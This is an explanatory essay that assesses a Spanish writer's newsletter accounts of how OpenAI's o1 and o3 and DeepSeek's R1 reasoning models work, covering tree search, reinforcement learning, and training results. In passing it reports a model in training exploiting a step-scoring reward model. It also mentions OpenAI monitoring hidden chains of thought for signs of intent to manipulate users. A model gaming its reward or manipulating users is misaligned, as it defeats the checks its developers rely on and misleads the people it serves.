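# Ignacio de Gregorio on OpenAI o1, o3 and test-time compute

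## De Gregorio's newsletter and the arrival of reasoning models

Ignacio de Gregorio Noblejas, who also signs as Nacho de Gregorio, is a writer based in Spain who explains artificial intelligence to readers outside the field. He has written about o1 and o3, reasoning models from the American company OpenAI. A language model is a neural network that learns to predict the next piece of text and produces answers by predicting one piece after another. A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out a long stretch of working before it answers. In September 2024, de Gregorio described o1 as a language model that searches over candidate thoughts with the help of scoring networks. By March 2025, he was describing reasoning models as language models that had learned by trial and error on problems with checkable answers. The picture of intelligence behind his explanations hardly changed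 between the two accounts.

### The writer and his readers

De Gregorio came to the subject from consulting. An undated KDnuggets profile, *Ignacio de Gregorio Noblejas*, described him as a technology consulting manager at PwC Spain who wrote in his free time for over 11,000 followers on Medium and about 3,000 readers of a weekly newsletter, TheTechOasis. His newsletter is now called TheWhiteBox. The addresses of the two oldest posts on its site still contain "thetechoasis-newsletter" and "ai-crypto", which suggests that he renamed the original newsletter and dropped crypto as a subject.

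De Gregorio's author page, TheWhiteBox's *Ignacio de Gregorio Noblejas*, lists power users, technology executives and investors among his readers. Paying subscribers to TheWhiteBox are promised complex AI concepts "in a language your grandad would understand". By August 2026, he was presenting himself as independent of the companies he covers in TheWhiteBox's *Honest Thoughts From a Vendor-free AI Analyst*. That independence limits his account of o1, because he had to reconstruct the model's workings from OpenAI's announcement and earlier research. At one point he says that he "would bet a lot of money" on a detail.

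De Gregorio gives his account in two texts. The first, TheWhiteBox's *OpenAI Launches o1. Here's All You Need to Know*, came out within days of the model's release. It is free to read until he turns to when to use o1 and when to use an ordinary model, and only subscribers can read that advice. The second is an essay in a March 2025 issue of TheWhiteBox, under the heading "60,500 Times Smaller… but Better". A tiny program that had finished a Pokémon game prompted the essay, but most of it is about how developers train reasoning models.

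Four dates place these texts:

- **12 September 2024.** OpenAI released o1-preview, an early version of o1, and the smaller o1-mini. The programmer Simon Willison (2024), in *Notes on OpenAI’s new o1 chain-of-thought models*, described both the same day.
- **20 December 2024.** OpenAI announced o3 without releasing it, as Goldman (2024), in *Sam Altman says OpenAI’s new o3 ‘reasoning’ models begin the ‘next phase’*, reported. The company skipped the name o2, a telecom firm's trademark.
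- **20 January 2025.** The Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a rival reasoning model. The blogger Zvi (2025), in *AI #100*, thought it at least "non-crazy" to call this the most important event of a day that was also a US presidential inauguration.
- **16 April 2025.** OpenAI (2025) released o3, together with the smaller o4-mini.

OpenAI has since retired o1-preview and o1-mini from its developer service and marked o1 for retirement, and o3 is no longer available in ChatGPT.

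### One sum, answered twice

A small problem is enough to introduce the vocabulary. A school buys 17 boxes of 24 pencils and gives away 59 pencils. How many are left?

A language model reads and writes in tokens, units of text that average about three quarters of an English word (de Gregorio puts a million tokens at around 750,000 words). The network runs once for every token it writes, and each run takes roughly the same amount of computation whether the token is easy or hard. A model that answers at once therefore has only a run or two to work out "349", and it may write "339" instead.

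If the same model writes out its working first, it can calculate that ten boxes hold 240 pencils and seven hold 168, which makes 408, and that taking away 59 leaves 349. This working is called a chain of thought. Each intermediate result becomes text that the network reads on later runs, so each run only has to do a small sum. The model can also check the total by multiplying 17 by 25 to get 425, then subtracting 17 to get 408 again. All this might take fifty tokens, and so about fifty runs of the network, where the bare answer took one. The computation spent on answering a question, as opposed to training, is called test-time compute or inference compute.

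Reinforcement learning can train a model to produce good working. The model attempts the pencil problem many times, and a program compares each final number with 349. An attempt that takes 7 times 24 to be 158 ends at 339 and gets no reward. The training algorithm then adjusts the network to make whatever it did in the successful attempts more likely. Nobody has to write an example solution. If attempts that end with a check reach 349 more often, the model learns to check its work more often.

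### What OpenAI disclosed about o1

OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024), the post that accompanied the release, describes o1's training in only a few sentences. OpenAI wrote that a "large-scale reinforcement learning algorithm" taught o1 to use its chain of thought productively, in a training process the company called highly data-efficient. Through this training, o1 learned to correct its mistakes, break hard steps into simpler ones and change approach when one was not working.

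OpenAI added two charts of o1's accuracy on AIME, a demanding American mathematics exam for high-school students. Accuracy rises with the compute used for reinforcement learning in one chart and with the compute used for each answer in the other. The compute axis is logarithmic, so each equal step along it multiplies the amount of compute. A steady climb therefore means that each further gain of the same size requires several times as much compute as the last.

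OpenAI left out nearly everything an engineer would need to repeat the work. It did not disclose the model's size, the problems it trained on, how it computed the rewards, or whether a separate program guides o1 while it answers. In some tests, OpenAI did add steps outside the model, taking a majority vote among 64 answers or using a learned scoring function to rank 1,000, but it reported those results separately from o1's single-answer results.

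OpenAI also hid the chain of thought and showed users a model-written summary instead. The company wanted to monitor the raw text for signs of, for example, an intention to manipulate the user. It argued that the model had to be free to write its thoughts unaltered for this to work, so OpenAI could not train the chain of thought to comply with its policies, and it did not want to show users text without that training. It also cited competitive advantage, which Willison took to mean that rivals might otherwise train their own models on o1's reasoning. He called the policy a big step backwards for developers, whom OpenAI billed for tokens they could not see. The company suggested that developers allow for about 25,000 of these tokens on a suitable question, or nearly 19,000 words by de Gregorio's ratio.

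Anyone trying to explain o1 in September 2024 thus had a paragraph on method, two charts and a handful of sample transcripts to work from. Little more information was available when o3 appeared. ARC Prize, the organisation behind the ARC-AGI puzzle benchmark, wrote in *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* that it could "only speculate" about the specifics of how o3 worked.

### Fast and slow thinking

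De Gregorio starts his o1 essay in TheWhiteBox with an analogy. If people judged your intelligence by your instant answers to hard questions, with no time to plan or go back and fix a mistake, you would look dumb. He argues that people had been judging GPT-4o, OpenAI's general-purpose model at the time, in this way. He then borrows a distinction from psychology that Daniel Kahneman's book *Thinking, Fast and Slow* made famous. System 1 thinking is fast and automatic, while System 2 thinking, which people use for mathematics or planning, is slow, deliberate and conscious. In his account, GPT-4o and every earlier model were System 1 thinkers, and o1 was the first attempt at a System 2 thinker.

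The analogy works well as a guide for users. It explains why an answer that takes a minute can beat one that takes a second, and why the extra minute is wasted on a question that needs no working. It also fits OpenAI's own evaluation, in which human raters preferred o1-preview to GPT-4o by a large margin in data analysis, coding and mathematics, but not on some natural-language tasks. OpenAI drew a similar analogy, to a person who thinks for a long time before answering.

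The analogy works much less well as a description of the two models. GPT-4o could also write a chain of thought. People had been getting ordinary models to do so since 2022 by adding a phrase such as "think step by step" to the question, and Willison introduced o1 as a specialised extension of that trick. One of the sample transcripts that OpenAI published with o1 shows both models attempting the same puzzle. The prompt contains a line of scrambled letters, its solution ("Think step by step"), and a second line to decode.

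GPT-4o did announce a step-by-step approach. It listed the scrambled words, remarked that there might be some pattern of letter shifts, and asked the user for more rules. o1-preview counted letters and found that every scrambled word was exactly twice as long as its solution, so that each pair of letters might stand for one. The first pair, "oy", had to give T. With letters numbered from A = 1, o is 15 and y is 25. The model tried the sum (40) and the difference (10), then the remainder of the sum after division by 26 (14, which is N), and none of them gave T. Then it tried the average:

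(15 + 25) / 2 = 20, and the twentieth letter is T.

It tested this rule on the rest of the solved line before using it on the new line. Near the end it miscounted the last word as 22 letters, but when it found a letter left over, it numbered the letters one by one and got 20. The decoded message was "There are three R's in strawberry".

Both models worked in steps, but o1-preview also made a guess, tested it, dropped it and carried on. OpenAI credits these habits to reinforcement learning. A single transcript, picked by the company itself, cannot show how often this difference appears, but it does show that "fast" and "slow" are the wrong terms for distinguishing the two models.

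The word "system" is also misleading because it suggests two separate faculties. o1 writes its long reasoning one token at a time, just as GPT-4o writes a short reply. Each token takes as long as any other, so o1 is slower because it writes more of them. The division between the two kinds of model also did not last. When OpenAI released o3, it announced that it was merging the reasoning of its o-series with the conversational abilities of its GPT-series.

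De Gregorio describes System 2 as conscious, but nothing OpenAI reported corresponds to this. The description also makes it easy to read the chain of thought as a transcript of what the model is actually doing. OpenAI was more careful, writing that the hidden chain of thought would let the company read the model's mind "assuming it is faithful and legible".

### The Bitter Lesson, compression and search

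De Gregorio explains why slow thinking should help by citing "The Bitter Lesson", a 2019 essay by Rich Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning. In TheWhiteBox, he writes that the lesson is that "no algorithmic or data breakthrough can compete with an increase in computation", provided that the computation goes into learning and search.

He is right about the second half, since Sutton does single out learning and search as the two kinds of method that keep improving as computation grows. But Sutton is criticizing the reliance on hand-built human knowledge, not algorithms as such. In chess, Go, speech recognition and computer vision, he finds that researchers built their own understanding of the field into their programs, which helped for a while, until a more general method with more computation overtook them. Learning and search are themselves algorithms, and somebody has to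 invent versions of them that can use more computation.

o1 fits Sutton's version of the lesson better than de Gregorio's. OpenAI presented the model as the product of a new training algorithm that made good use of its data, which sounds a lot like an algorithmic and data breakthrough. But the company credited o1's strategies to reinforcement learning, not to rules of reasoning written by its researchers, and the results improved with more computation. *o1 a technical primer*, an explainer on the AI safety research site Alignment Forum, likewise calls gains from longer thinking "a new frontier of the bitter lesson".

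De Gregorio builds on Sutton's pair to derive his own formula, in which intelligence consists of knowledge compression plus active search. Compression is his name for what a language model gains from its first training on huge amounts of text. The term is apt and has an exact mathematical basis. If a model gives the next token a probability *p*, an ideal code needs −log₂ *p* bits to store that token. A token given a probability of one half takes 1 bit, and one given 1 in 1,024 takes 10. Better prediction therefore makes files shorter, and a network has to pick up the patterns in its text to predict well.

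Search, in his formula, means exploring several possible routes to a solution instead of having to be right on the first try. Search and the model's compressed knowledge depend on each other. If a problem needs ten steps in a row, with fifty conceivable moves at each, a blind search has 50¹⁰ possible sequences to explore, or nearly a hundred quadrillion. If the model's knowledge narrows each choice to two plausible moves, 2¹⁰ = 1,024 sequences remain. This is what de Gregorio means when he writes that a model can make open-ended questions solvable by suggesting logical paths to explore.

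He links each half to a scaling law. Under the first, which had driven investment in AI for years, more text and a larger model give better compression. The new law, which he credits to the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, is "the longer my model thinks, the better it thinks".

The formula doesn't specify where the search takes place. It could be explicit search, in which a separate program around the model generates and prunes candidate steps. De Gregorio's essay describes o1 as doing something close to this. It could also be implicit search, in which the model tries and abandons ideas within one continuous chain of thought, as o1-preview did with the cipher. *o1 a technical primer* takes this to be all that o1 does. Interconnects' *OpenAI's o1 using "search" was a PSYOP* explores the possibility that all of the "search" takes place in the reinforcement learning during training.

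De Gregorio's two halves also don't account for one of OpenAI's two charts. He has one law for training on text and another for thinking time, but the compute in the training chart went into reinforcement learning. His o1 essay presents reinforcement learning mainly as a component that proposes new thoughts while the model answers. Sutton's "learning" includes trial and error as well as absorbing existing text, so it covers the training OpenAI described, but De Gregorio's "compression" does not. This turned out to be a large omission, since by April 2025 OpenAI reported that it had raised both training compute and thinking time by another order of magnitude for o3 and that performance was still climbing. De Gregorio had already addressed this in the March 2025 issue of TheWhiteBox, which treats exploration as a phase of training and shortens his formula to "intuition-guided exploration".

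## The 2024 account: o1 as a search over candidate thoughts

De Gregorio's reconstruction of o1, in TheWhiteBox, has four steps:

1. Planning: the model's first output is a plan for approaching the problem.
2. First search: the model draws on its stored knowledge to add to its own context, and generates several possible routes to a solution.
3. Exploration: it follows these routes, refines them and backs up when one reaches a dead end.
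4. Convergence: once it settles on a solution, it gives the user the answer and a summary of its thinking.

Most of the mechanism is in the exploration step, which de Gregorio describes as an explicit search over a tree whose branches are possible next thoughts. Branches multiply quickly, so the system needs a way to choose which ones to develop further. De Gregorio proposes scoring each thought in two ways. A Q-function, which is a separate neural network, estimates how likely the thought is to lead to a good outcome, and an AI critic reviews the thought and gives its own score. A parameter called alpha sets how much each score counts.

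De Gregorio is more certain about some parts of this account than others. He introduces the four steps as "something very similar" to the actual process. He bases the Q-function and the critic on "previous research", but describes both as if they were known parts of o1. He says the critic is "probably" the same language model, and that the method for combining the scores is "most likely" close to that of an earlier system called Agent Q. The only claim he bets "a lot of money" on is that OpenAI does not use Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS).

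De Gregorio's only evidence from o1 itself is an exchange in which a user on X asked the model to play a cat version of the programmer John Carmack and explain its thinking. He concedes that nobody had fully confirmed the explanation. The exchange is weak evidence in any case, because a language model trained on text about planning and search can write such a description whether or not a search program is running.

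### The formula in Agent Q

Putta, Mills and colleagues (2024), in *Agent Q*, built a system that carries out tasks on websites, such as booking a restaurant table. At each web page, a language model proposes several actions. The same base model, acting as critic, ranks them by how useful they look. The value of taking action *a* after history *h* is a weighted average:

Q(h, a) = α · Q̃(h, a) + (1 − α) · Q̂(h, a)

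Q̃ is the average reward from earlier attempts that took this action, with 1 for success and 0 for failure. Q̂ is a value based on the critic's ranking. α sets how much each counts, from only Q̂ at 0 to only Q̃ at 1.

De Gregorio's example is getting to Singapore as fast as possible. A suggestion to use flying pigs should get a low score, and a suggestion to buy a ticket from the nearest airport should get a higher one. The table below adds a second ticket to show what alpha does. All the numbers are invented.

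| Thought | Q̃ (attempts) | Q̂ (critic) | Score at α = 0.5 | Score at α = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ride a flying pig | 0.00 | 0.05 | 0.025 | 0.01 |
| Buy a direct ticket | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| Buy a ticket with one change | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.675 | 0.72 |

The pig loses however much weight the attempts carry. The critic prefers the direct flight, but in this example that flight was sold out in half of the attempts, so the ticket with one change wins once the attempts carry enough weight.

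De Gregorio calls the Q-function "another neural network", but Q̃ in Agent Q is a running average that the program updates after each attempt. If the direct ticket has succeeded in two of four attempts and a fifth succeeds, its value rises from 0.50 to (0.50 × 4 + 1) / 5 = 0.60.

De Gregorio also treats the weighted score as the rule that steers the search. Putta and colleagues use it to produce training data: they take pairs of actions whose scores differ by more than a set threshold, and train the model to prefer the better one. The critic's ranking does help to guide the search, but the main rule for choosing the next action to explore is

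Q + c · √(log N / (1 + n))

where N counts the visits to the current page and n the visits to the page that the action leads to. The square root is a bonus for actions that the search has rarely tried, and c sets its size.

On a live booking site, the language model Llama 3 70B completed 18.6% of the tasks before this training and 81.7% after it. When the search also ran during the task, the figure rose to 95.4%. De Gregorio therefore had a recent and successful example of what he thought OpenAI was doing. But web browsing suits explicit search unusually well, because each click is a separate step and a booking either goes through or fails. It is much harder to tell where one step of a mathematical argument ends, or whether an unfinished argument is going well.

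### Does "non-differentiable" rule out tree search?

The running average comes from MCTS. In each round, the program follows promising branches to the edge of the tree, adds a new branch, plays it out to an ending and uses the result to update every branch on the way back. De Gregorio argues that OpenAI cannot be using this method because it is non-differentiable, which would make the reinforcement learning impossible to scale. He bets that OpenAI copied AlphaZero, the DeepMind program that taught itself chess, shogi and Go. He writes that AlphaZero uses a neural network to estimate the score without simulating the future.

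MCTS is indeed non-differentiable. Training adjusts a network by calculating how a tiny change in each of its internal numbers would change the result, and a choice between two branches doesn't change smoothly. But the calculation does not have to pass through the search. AlphaZero uses MCTS to choose its moves, and its network replaces only the playing-out of each game to the end, by estimating from the current position who is likely to win. The network then trains on the moves the search ranked highest and the results of the games. Agent Q also searches first and trains on the results afterwards.

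A reward doesn't have to be differentiable either. The program that checks answers to the pencil problem against 349 returns only right or wrong, and reinforcement learning can use that. *DeepSearch* (2025) builds MCTS into the reinforcement learning of a reasoning model with 1.5 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. De Gregorio may have been right that OpenAI did not use MCTS, but his reason does not support the bet. AlphaZero is also an odd alternative to MCTS, because it uses MCTS itself.

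### The token diagram and the summaries

De Gregorio also takes a diagram from OpenAI to show that o1 generates hidden reasoning tokens, then output tokens, and repeats the process several times to refine its answer. The diagram is probably the one in *Reasoning models*, a page of OpenAI's developer documentation, whose caption describes "a multi-step conversation between a user and an assistant". In that diagram, each repetition is a new turn of the conversation, which begins when the user writes again, rather than a refinement of the same answer. The model keeps the earlier messages and answers but discards its earlier reasoning.

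OpenAI's documentation for the o1 models already included this explanation. A reply in the developer forum thread *How does multi-turn conversation work in the o1-preview Chat Completion API?* quotes the same caption from it. The current page also describes newer models, such as GPT-5.5, that can produce visible text between stretches of reasoning. De Gregorio's alternating pattern fits those models better than it fits o1, although their documentation does not describe repeated drafts of one answer either.

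De Gregorio writes that the model behind o1's visible summaries "most likely" came from OpenAI's prover-verifier research, in which a strong model learned to write solutions that a weaker model could check. The guess is reasonable, since both projects concern text that people can follow, but the prover-verifier method trains a model to explain its own solution clearly rather than to summarize another model's thoughts. OpenAI's documentation mentions "concise" and "detailed" summarizers but does not explain how the company trained them.

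### One model, or a model inside a search program?

These slips don't settle whether o1 searches the way de Gregorio describes. The most direct evidence comes from a thread by OpenAI researcher Nat McAleese about the o3 announcement in December 2024, which Zvi reproduces in *o3, Oh My*. McAleese described o1 as "just" a language model trained with reinforcement learning, and attributed o3 to more of the same training. That leaves no obvious place for a second network that scores thoughts. But this is one remark in a promotional thread, and a description of the model could leave out a program that runs around it.

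Outsiders had to work from less. Sasha Rush, a computer science professor, gave a lecture on how a company might train a model like o1, and Interconnects lists his four "suspects":

- Guess and check: the model makes many attempts and learns from those that a verifier accepts.
- Process rewards: a scoring model rates the individual steps as well as the final answer.
- Search in the style of AlphaZero: a program explores a tree of possible steps, and the model learns from what it finds.
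- Learning to correct: the model learns from reasoning that contains mistakes and their repair.

All four are ways to train a model. Even if OpenAI used tree search in training, the finished model could answer in one continuous chain of thought. In a comment that Zvi quotes, the researcher known as Davidad suggested that o1 does no tree search while it answers, because training has distilled the search into the model. For De Gregorio's account to be right, the tree, the Q-function and the critic must run while the user waits.

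Nathan Lambert, who writes Interconnects, initially made a guess close to de Gregorio's. In his first post on o1, he suggested that the model was trained with rewards for each step and that it answered using a shallow search, with a verifier for each step. In December 2024, he argued the opposite, that reinforcement learning alone could produce a model like o1.

OpenAI's chart of accuracy against test-time compute gives the impression that OpenAI could set the amount of compute for each answer, for example by widening a search. Lambert pointed out that anyone could draw a similar chart without a search program by asking the model the same questions many times, sorting the responses by length and working out the accuracy of each group. He also doubted that a language model could reliably produce one step at a time for a program to branch from and verify. When his own team trained a model called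 Tulu 3 on checkable answers for longer than was useful, the model began to write phrases like "wait, let me check that" several times in one chain of thought.

The Tulu 3 observation matters most because it shows self-checking without a critic. The rest of the argument shows what OpenAI could have done, but Lambert had no inside knowledge of what it did. He also suspected that OpenAI used language models to judge intermediate reasoning during training, so something like de Gregorio's critic may have helped train o1 without being part of the finished product.

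OpenAI's sample transcripts point to the same conclusion. The one for the cipher puzzle still includes the sum, the difference and the remainder, each followed by the next idea, which is implicit search. If an outside program had pruned the bad branches, the text should have gone fairly directly to the average of the two letters. A commenter on Interconnects made a similar point, but added that a company could search during training, rewrite the results as one chain with a wrong turn and a correction, and train the model on that.

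### Chollet's guess about o3

When OpenAI announced o3, François Chollet, the creator of the ARC-AGI puzzles, proposed a mechanism very similar to De Gregorio's. He suggested on the ARC Prize site that o3 searches through possible chains of thought in a way "perhaps not too dissimilar to AlphaZero-style Monte-Carlo tree search", presumably guided by an evaluator model. He labelled this as speculation, based mainly on the fact that o3 could use tens of millions of tokens on a single puzzle, which he took to mean that it was exploring an enormous number of paths.

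Lambert answered him the same day in Interconnects' *OpenAI's o3* (2024). ARC Prize had tested o3 on the 100 puzzles in its semi-private set. The most expensive setting, with 1,024 samples per puzzle, used 5.7 billion tokens, or about 56,000 per sample, a length that one chain of thought can reach. The cheaper setting, with 6 samples per puzzle, used 33.5 million tokens, which is also about 56,000 per sample. On the 400 public puzzles, the averages per sample were lower, at roughly 46,000 tokens in the cheaper setting and 23,000 in the expensive one.

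The huge totals therefore don't require a tree search. A model could also reach them by writing many separate chains, with a simple rule such as a majority vote then picking the answer. Lambert thought this was the likely set-up, but ARC Prize did not say how the system chose among its samples, so an evaluator may have guided it. Lambert sympathized with what he saw as Chollet's mistake and admitted in a footnote that he had made the same one about o1.

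### DeepSeek's failed attempts at search

DeepSeek had tried to build something close to the system in de Gregorio's essay. *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) describes two methods that the company tried early in R1's development and then gave up.

One was a process reward model, a network that scores each step of the reasoning. DeepSeek found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to determine whether a given step was correct. Automatic labels were not good enough, and people could not label enough steps by hand. The model in training also learned to exploit the reward model, producing steps that scored well without being good. DeepSeek could retrain the reward model, but that took more computation and complicated the process.

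The other was MCTS, which DeepSeek tried after being inspired by AlphaGo and AlphaZero. The company prompted its model to tag each reasoning step so that a program could branch between steps. A value model, the counterpart of de Gregorio's Q-function, guided the search towards answers. DeepSeek then trained both the language model and the value model on the resulting questions and answers, and repeated the cycle.

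DeepSeek ran into trouble when it tried to scale this up. A chess position usually has a few dozen legal moves, but a language model chooses each token from a vocabulary of many thousands, so the tree grows far faster. DeepSeek capped the extensions at each node, but the search could then get stuck on a mediocre line and miss better ones. DeepSeek also struggled to train a good value model, and a poor one misdirected every step of the search. AlphaGo's search improved as its value model improved during training, but DeepSeek could not reproduce that cycle with text.

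These difficulties partly support de Gregorio's claim that MCTS would not scale, although he blamed differentiability and the actual obstacles were the size of the tree and the quality of the scores. The difficulties also count against his own proposal to replace simulations with a neural network's estimates, because the search would then depend even more on a network that DeepSeek found hard to train.

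*Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) points out that DeepSeek does not say whether these attempts came before or after R1-Zero, the version of R1 trained by reinforcement learning alone. The company may have turned to the simpler method because search had failed, or dropped search because the simpler method was already working. DeepSeek also warns that its failures with process reward models and MCTS do not show that either method is incapable of producing a good reasoning model. It found process reward models useful for ranking finished answers, and thinks MCTS can still improve a trained model's results while the model is answering.

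R1 shows that a strong reasoning model does not need explicit search. DeepSeek published the model's weights, the numbers set during training, so anyone with enough hardware can run it and watch it check its work and change approach in a single chain of thought. This doesn't prove how OpenAI built o1, because OpenAI may have solved problems that DeepSeek could not. But together with McAleese's description and the dead ends in o1's transcripts, it makes a single model trained by reinforcement learning a much more likely explanation for o1 than explicit search. In that case, De Gregorio's planning, exploration and backtracking are a fair outline of what o1 writes in its chain of thought, but o1 probably never had the Q-function, the critic or alpha.

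## The 2025 account: imitation followed by trial and error

By March 2025, de Gregorio explained reasoning models in terms of two phases of training, which he describes in an essay in TheWhiteBox. He no longer used a tree, a Q-function or a critic to explain them.

In the first phase, pre-training, the model learns by imitating internet text. De Gregorio thinks this works well when there is plenty to imitate, but it also encourages memorization, and people seldom write down how they reached an answer. In the second phase, the model learns by exploration. Developers give it problems and reward it for solving them, which he compares to guiding someone in a game of "hot or cold". He calls this "intuition-guided exploration", with the intuition coming from pre-training.

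The search has therefore moved from an outside program into the model's own text. During training, the model learns to reflect, backtrack and try alternatives as it writes.

The comparison to "hot or cold" is slightly misleading, because a player of that game gets feedback at every step, while R1, de Gregorio's main example, learned mostly from a single score for each finished answer.

### How DeepSeek trained R1-Zero and R1

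De Gregorio leaves out the model that best fits his description. DeepSeek first trained R1-Zero with reinforcement learning alone, then used R1-Zero's output to help build R1. The version of *DeepSeek-R1* that Nature published in September 2025 describes both models.

R1-Zero began as DeepSeek-V3-Base, a model that had only been pre-trained. At each training step, DeepSeek gave it 32 questions and sampled 16 answers to each. A program compared mathematical answers with the known solutions and ran code against tests. The model also received a reward for keeping its reasoning separate from its answer, but nothing scored the reasoning itself.

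To turn these rewards into training, DeepSeek compared each answer with the others in its group:

A = (r − mean reward of the group) / (standard deviation of the group's rewards)

Suppose the model makes four attempts at the pencil problem and gets 349, 339, 408 and 467. Only the first is right, so the rewards are 1, 0, 0 and 0. Their mean is 0.25 and their standard deviation is 0.433.

- The right answer gets (1 − 0.25) / 0.433 = +1.73.
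- Each wrong answer gets (0 − 0.25) / 0.433 = −0.58.

The training algorithm then makes the text of the first attempt more likely and the text of the other three less likely. Two other terms in the formula stop any one update from changing the model too much. If three of the four attempts had been right, each correct one would have received only +0.58, so a success counts for more when it is rare. If all four had been right, or all four wrong, the model would have learned nothing from them.

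An older method trains a second network, usually about as large as the model, to predict the reward from a partial answer. DeepSeek found this prediction especially hard for long reasoning, because the model may later retract what it has written. The group average makes the second network unnecessary, so R1-Zero had no counterpart to de Gregorio's Q-function, even in training.

Over 10,400 training steps, R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME exam rose from 15.6% to 77.9%. Its answers grew longer, and words such as "wait", "mistake" and "check" became five to seven times as common. But its answers were hard to read and mixed English with Chinese, and it was weak at tasks such as writing. DeepSeek built R1 to fix these problems, in four stages that alternated between fine-tuning (further training on example answers) and reinforcement learning. AlpacaEval 2.0, in the last column, uses another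 model to judge open-ended answers.

| Model | What DeepSeek did | AIME 2024 | AlpacaEval 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1-Zero | Reinforcement learning alone | 77.9 | 24.7 |
| R1, stage 1 | Fine-tuning on thousands of readable chains of thought | 59.0 | 50.1 |
| R1, stage 2 | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems | 74.0 | 55.8 |
| R1, stage 3 | Fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples | 78.1 | 62.1 |
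| R1, final | Reinforcement learning on checkable problems and human preferences | 79.8 | 87.6 |

The examples for the first stage came from R1-Zero. DeepSeek kept answers that were correct and readable, had people rewrite some of them in a conversational style, and used a language model to rewrite more in the same way. In the second stage, it added a reward for staying in one language. In the third, it sampled new answers from the second-stage model, kept the correct ones and mixed in examples of writing, translation and other tasks. In the last stage, it added reward models, which are networks trained to predict which answers people would prefer or consider safe.

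R1 ended up barely better than R1-Zero on the AIME, but far better at open-ended questions. The extra stages mostly made a capable reasoner usable. DeepSeek estimated that all this cost $294,000, excluding the base model and assuming a rental price of $2 per GPU hour.

### De Gregorio's details

De Gregorio writes that DeepSeek gave its model a small "cold start" and then an exploration set of over 800,000 verifiable examples. He is right about the cold start, but the 800,000 examples are the fine-tuning set from stage 3, which the model learned to imitate rather than use for exploration. About 200,000 of them were unrelated to reasoning. Reinforcement learning used about 80,000 checkable problems, roughly a tenth of his figure: 26,000 in mathematics, 22,000 in science, 17,000 in coding and 15,000 in logic.

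He also calls R1 "the first real LLM explorer", though he adds that o3 probably came before it and that OpenAI did not acknowledge this until later. But o1, which also learned to reason by trial and error, came out four months before R1. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes o1 as among the first large-scale uses of reinforcement learning for reasoning, and R1 as the first model with published weights to match it. R1 was new because outsiders could read how DeepSeek made it.

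De Gregorio states as fact that o3 is GPT-4o with reasoning training added. He gives no source, so this is best treated as a guess.

His sharp distinction between imitation and exploration is harder to defend. He asks how a model trained for imitation can explore, and answers, "Well, it can't." Yet the same issue of TheWhiteBox reports that a team at Hugging Face, a company that hosts open models, fine-tuned a model called OlympicCoder on R1's reasoning. By imitating R1, the larger version learned to beat it on problems from a programming olympiad. Exploration may be needed to discover a way of reasoning, but another model can then learn it by imitation.

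### Where the reflection came from

De Gregorio claims that R1 "autonomously learned" to reflect on its thoughts, backtrack and look for alternatives. This is doubtful for R1, because DeepSeek chose first-stage training examples that included reflection and verification. DeepSeek also warns that R1's vivid style of thinking comes mainly from DeepSeek's own engineering. R1-Zero is a fairer test of the claim because it had no such examples.

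Even R1-Zero was trained from a model, DeepSeek-V3-Base, that already produced a fair amount of self-reflection. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) ran this base model on 500 competition mathematics questions. They searched its answers for phrases such as "double-check" and "think again", then used a second language model to weed out false matches. In one answer, the base model broke off with "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again."

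Reinforcement learning made this behaviour more common, but reflection did not always help. Liu and colleagues took questions on which R1-Zero sometimes reflected, sampled 100 answers to each, and compared those with and without reflection. In nearly half the cases, the reflective answers were no more accurate. They add that reflection could still help during training by leading the model to try more approaches.

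Longer answers are ambiguous evidence too. Liu and colleagues note that the usual form of the group-relative method divides each answer's effect by its length. A wrong answer of 1,000 tokens gets a tenth of the penalty per token of a wrong answer of 100 tokens, so the model can learn to make its wrong answers longer. When they trained a small model without this division, wrong answers became much shorter and accuracy did not suffer.

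DeepSeek's best evidence for a new behaviour is that R1-Zero hardly used the word "wait" early in training but used it heavily after step 8,000. However, DeepSeek doubled the maximum answer length at step 8,200, which may have contributed to the change.

DeepSeek says that base models have substantial potential for reasoning before any reinforcement learning. V3-Base's training data included a great deal of mathematics and code, including some web pages with answers written by OpenAI's models. So trial and error made the base model's existing habit of reflection much more frequent, whereas de Gregorio suggests that it created the habit.

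### New ability or better reliability?

A harder question is whether this training lets a model solve problems that were previously out of its reach. Yue and colleagues tested this with a measure called pass@k, the share of problems for which at least one of *k* sampled answers is correct. If a model solves a problem with probability *p* on each try, its chance of success within *k* tries is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

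A hypothetical base model solves problem A on 10% of tries and problem B on 2%. Training raises A to 90% but lowers B to zero. With one try per problem, average accuracy rises from 6% to 45%. With 256 tries, the base model almost certainly solves both problems, while the trained model can still solve only A.

This is roughly what Yue and colleagues found. They compared base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with versions trained on checkable answers, mainly in mathematics. (For code and images, the starting models had already had some fine-tuning.) In one experiment, 450 steps of training on competition mathematics had these effects on problems the model had not trained on:

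| Model | Solved with 1 try | Solved within 256 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Base model | 10.2% | 69.1% |
| After training | 28.3% | 63.9% |

On the 30 problems of the 2024 AIME, one base model solved 23 at least once. Its trained version solved 19 of those 23 and no others. Lucky guesses do not seem to explain the base models' results. Yue and colleagues read the base model's correct answers to the hardest problems in a set of school mathematics, and found at least one sound chain of thought for 24 of the 25 problems it had solved. They concluded that the training makes a model better at finding solutions it could already produce, but does not give it new ones.

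Their own data are a little less one-sided than that. When they compared six training algorithms in a shorter run, the model trained with Reinforce++ scored about half a point higher than the base model at 256 tries on all three problem sets. The differences are tiny, but they do not look like a hard ceiling.

*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) disputed the conclusion. It proposed a stricter measure that also judges the chain of thought, and argued that the training does promote correct reasoning. The stricter measure would matter most in mathematics, where a model with hundreds of tries can get the right number by chance. Yue and colleagues had checked for this by hand, but only on small samples.

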